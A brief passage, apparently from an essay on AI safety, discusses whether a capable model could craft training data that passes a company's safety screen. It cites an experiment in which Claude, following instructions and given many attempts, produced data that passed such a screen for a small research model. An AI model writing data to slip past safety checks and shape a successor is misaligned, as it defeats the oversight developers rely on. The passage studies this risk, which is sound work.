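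A capable model could also try to write data that pass the company's checks, instead of relying on an accidental signal in its data. The experiment by Balcells Obeso and colleagues supports this part of the argument, because Claude, given enough attempts, wrote the data that passed the safety screen. However, Claude was following instructions, and the target was a small research model rather than its own successor.
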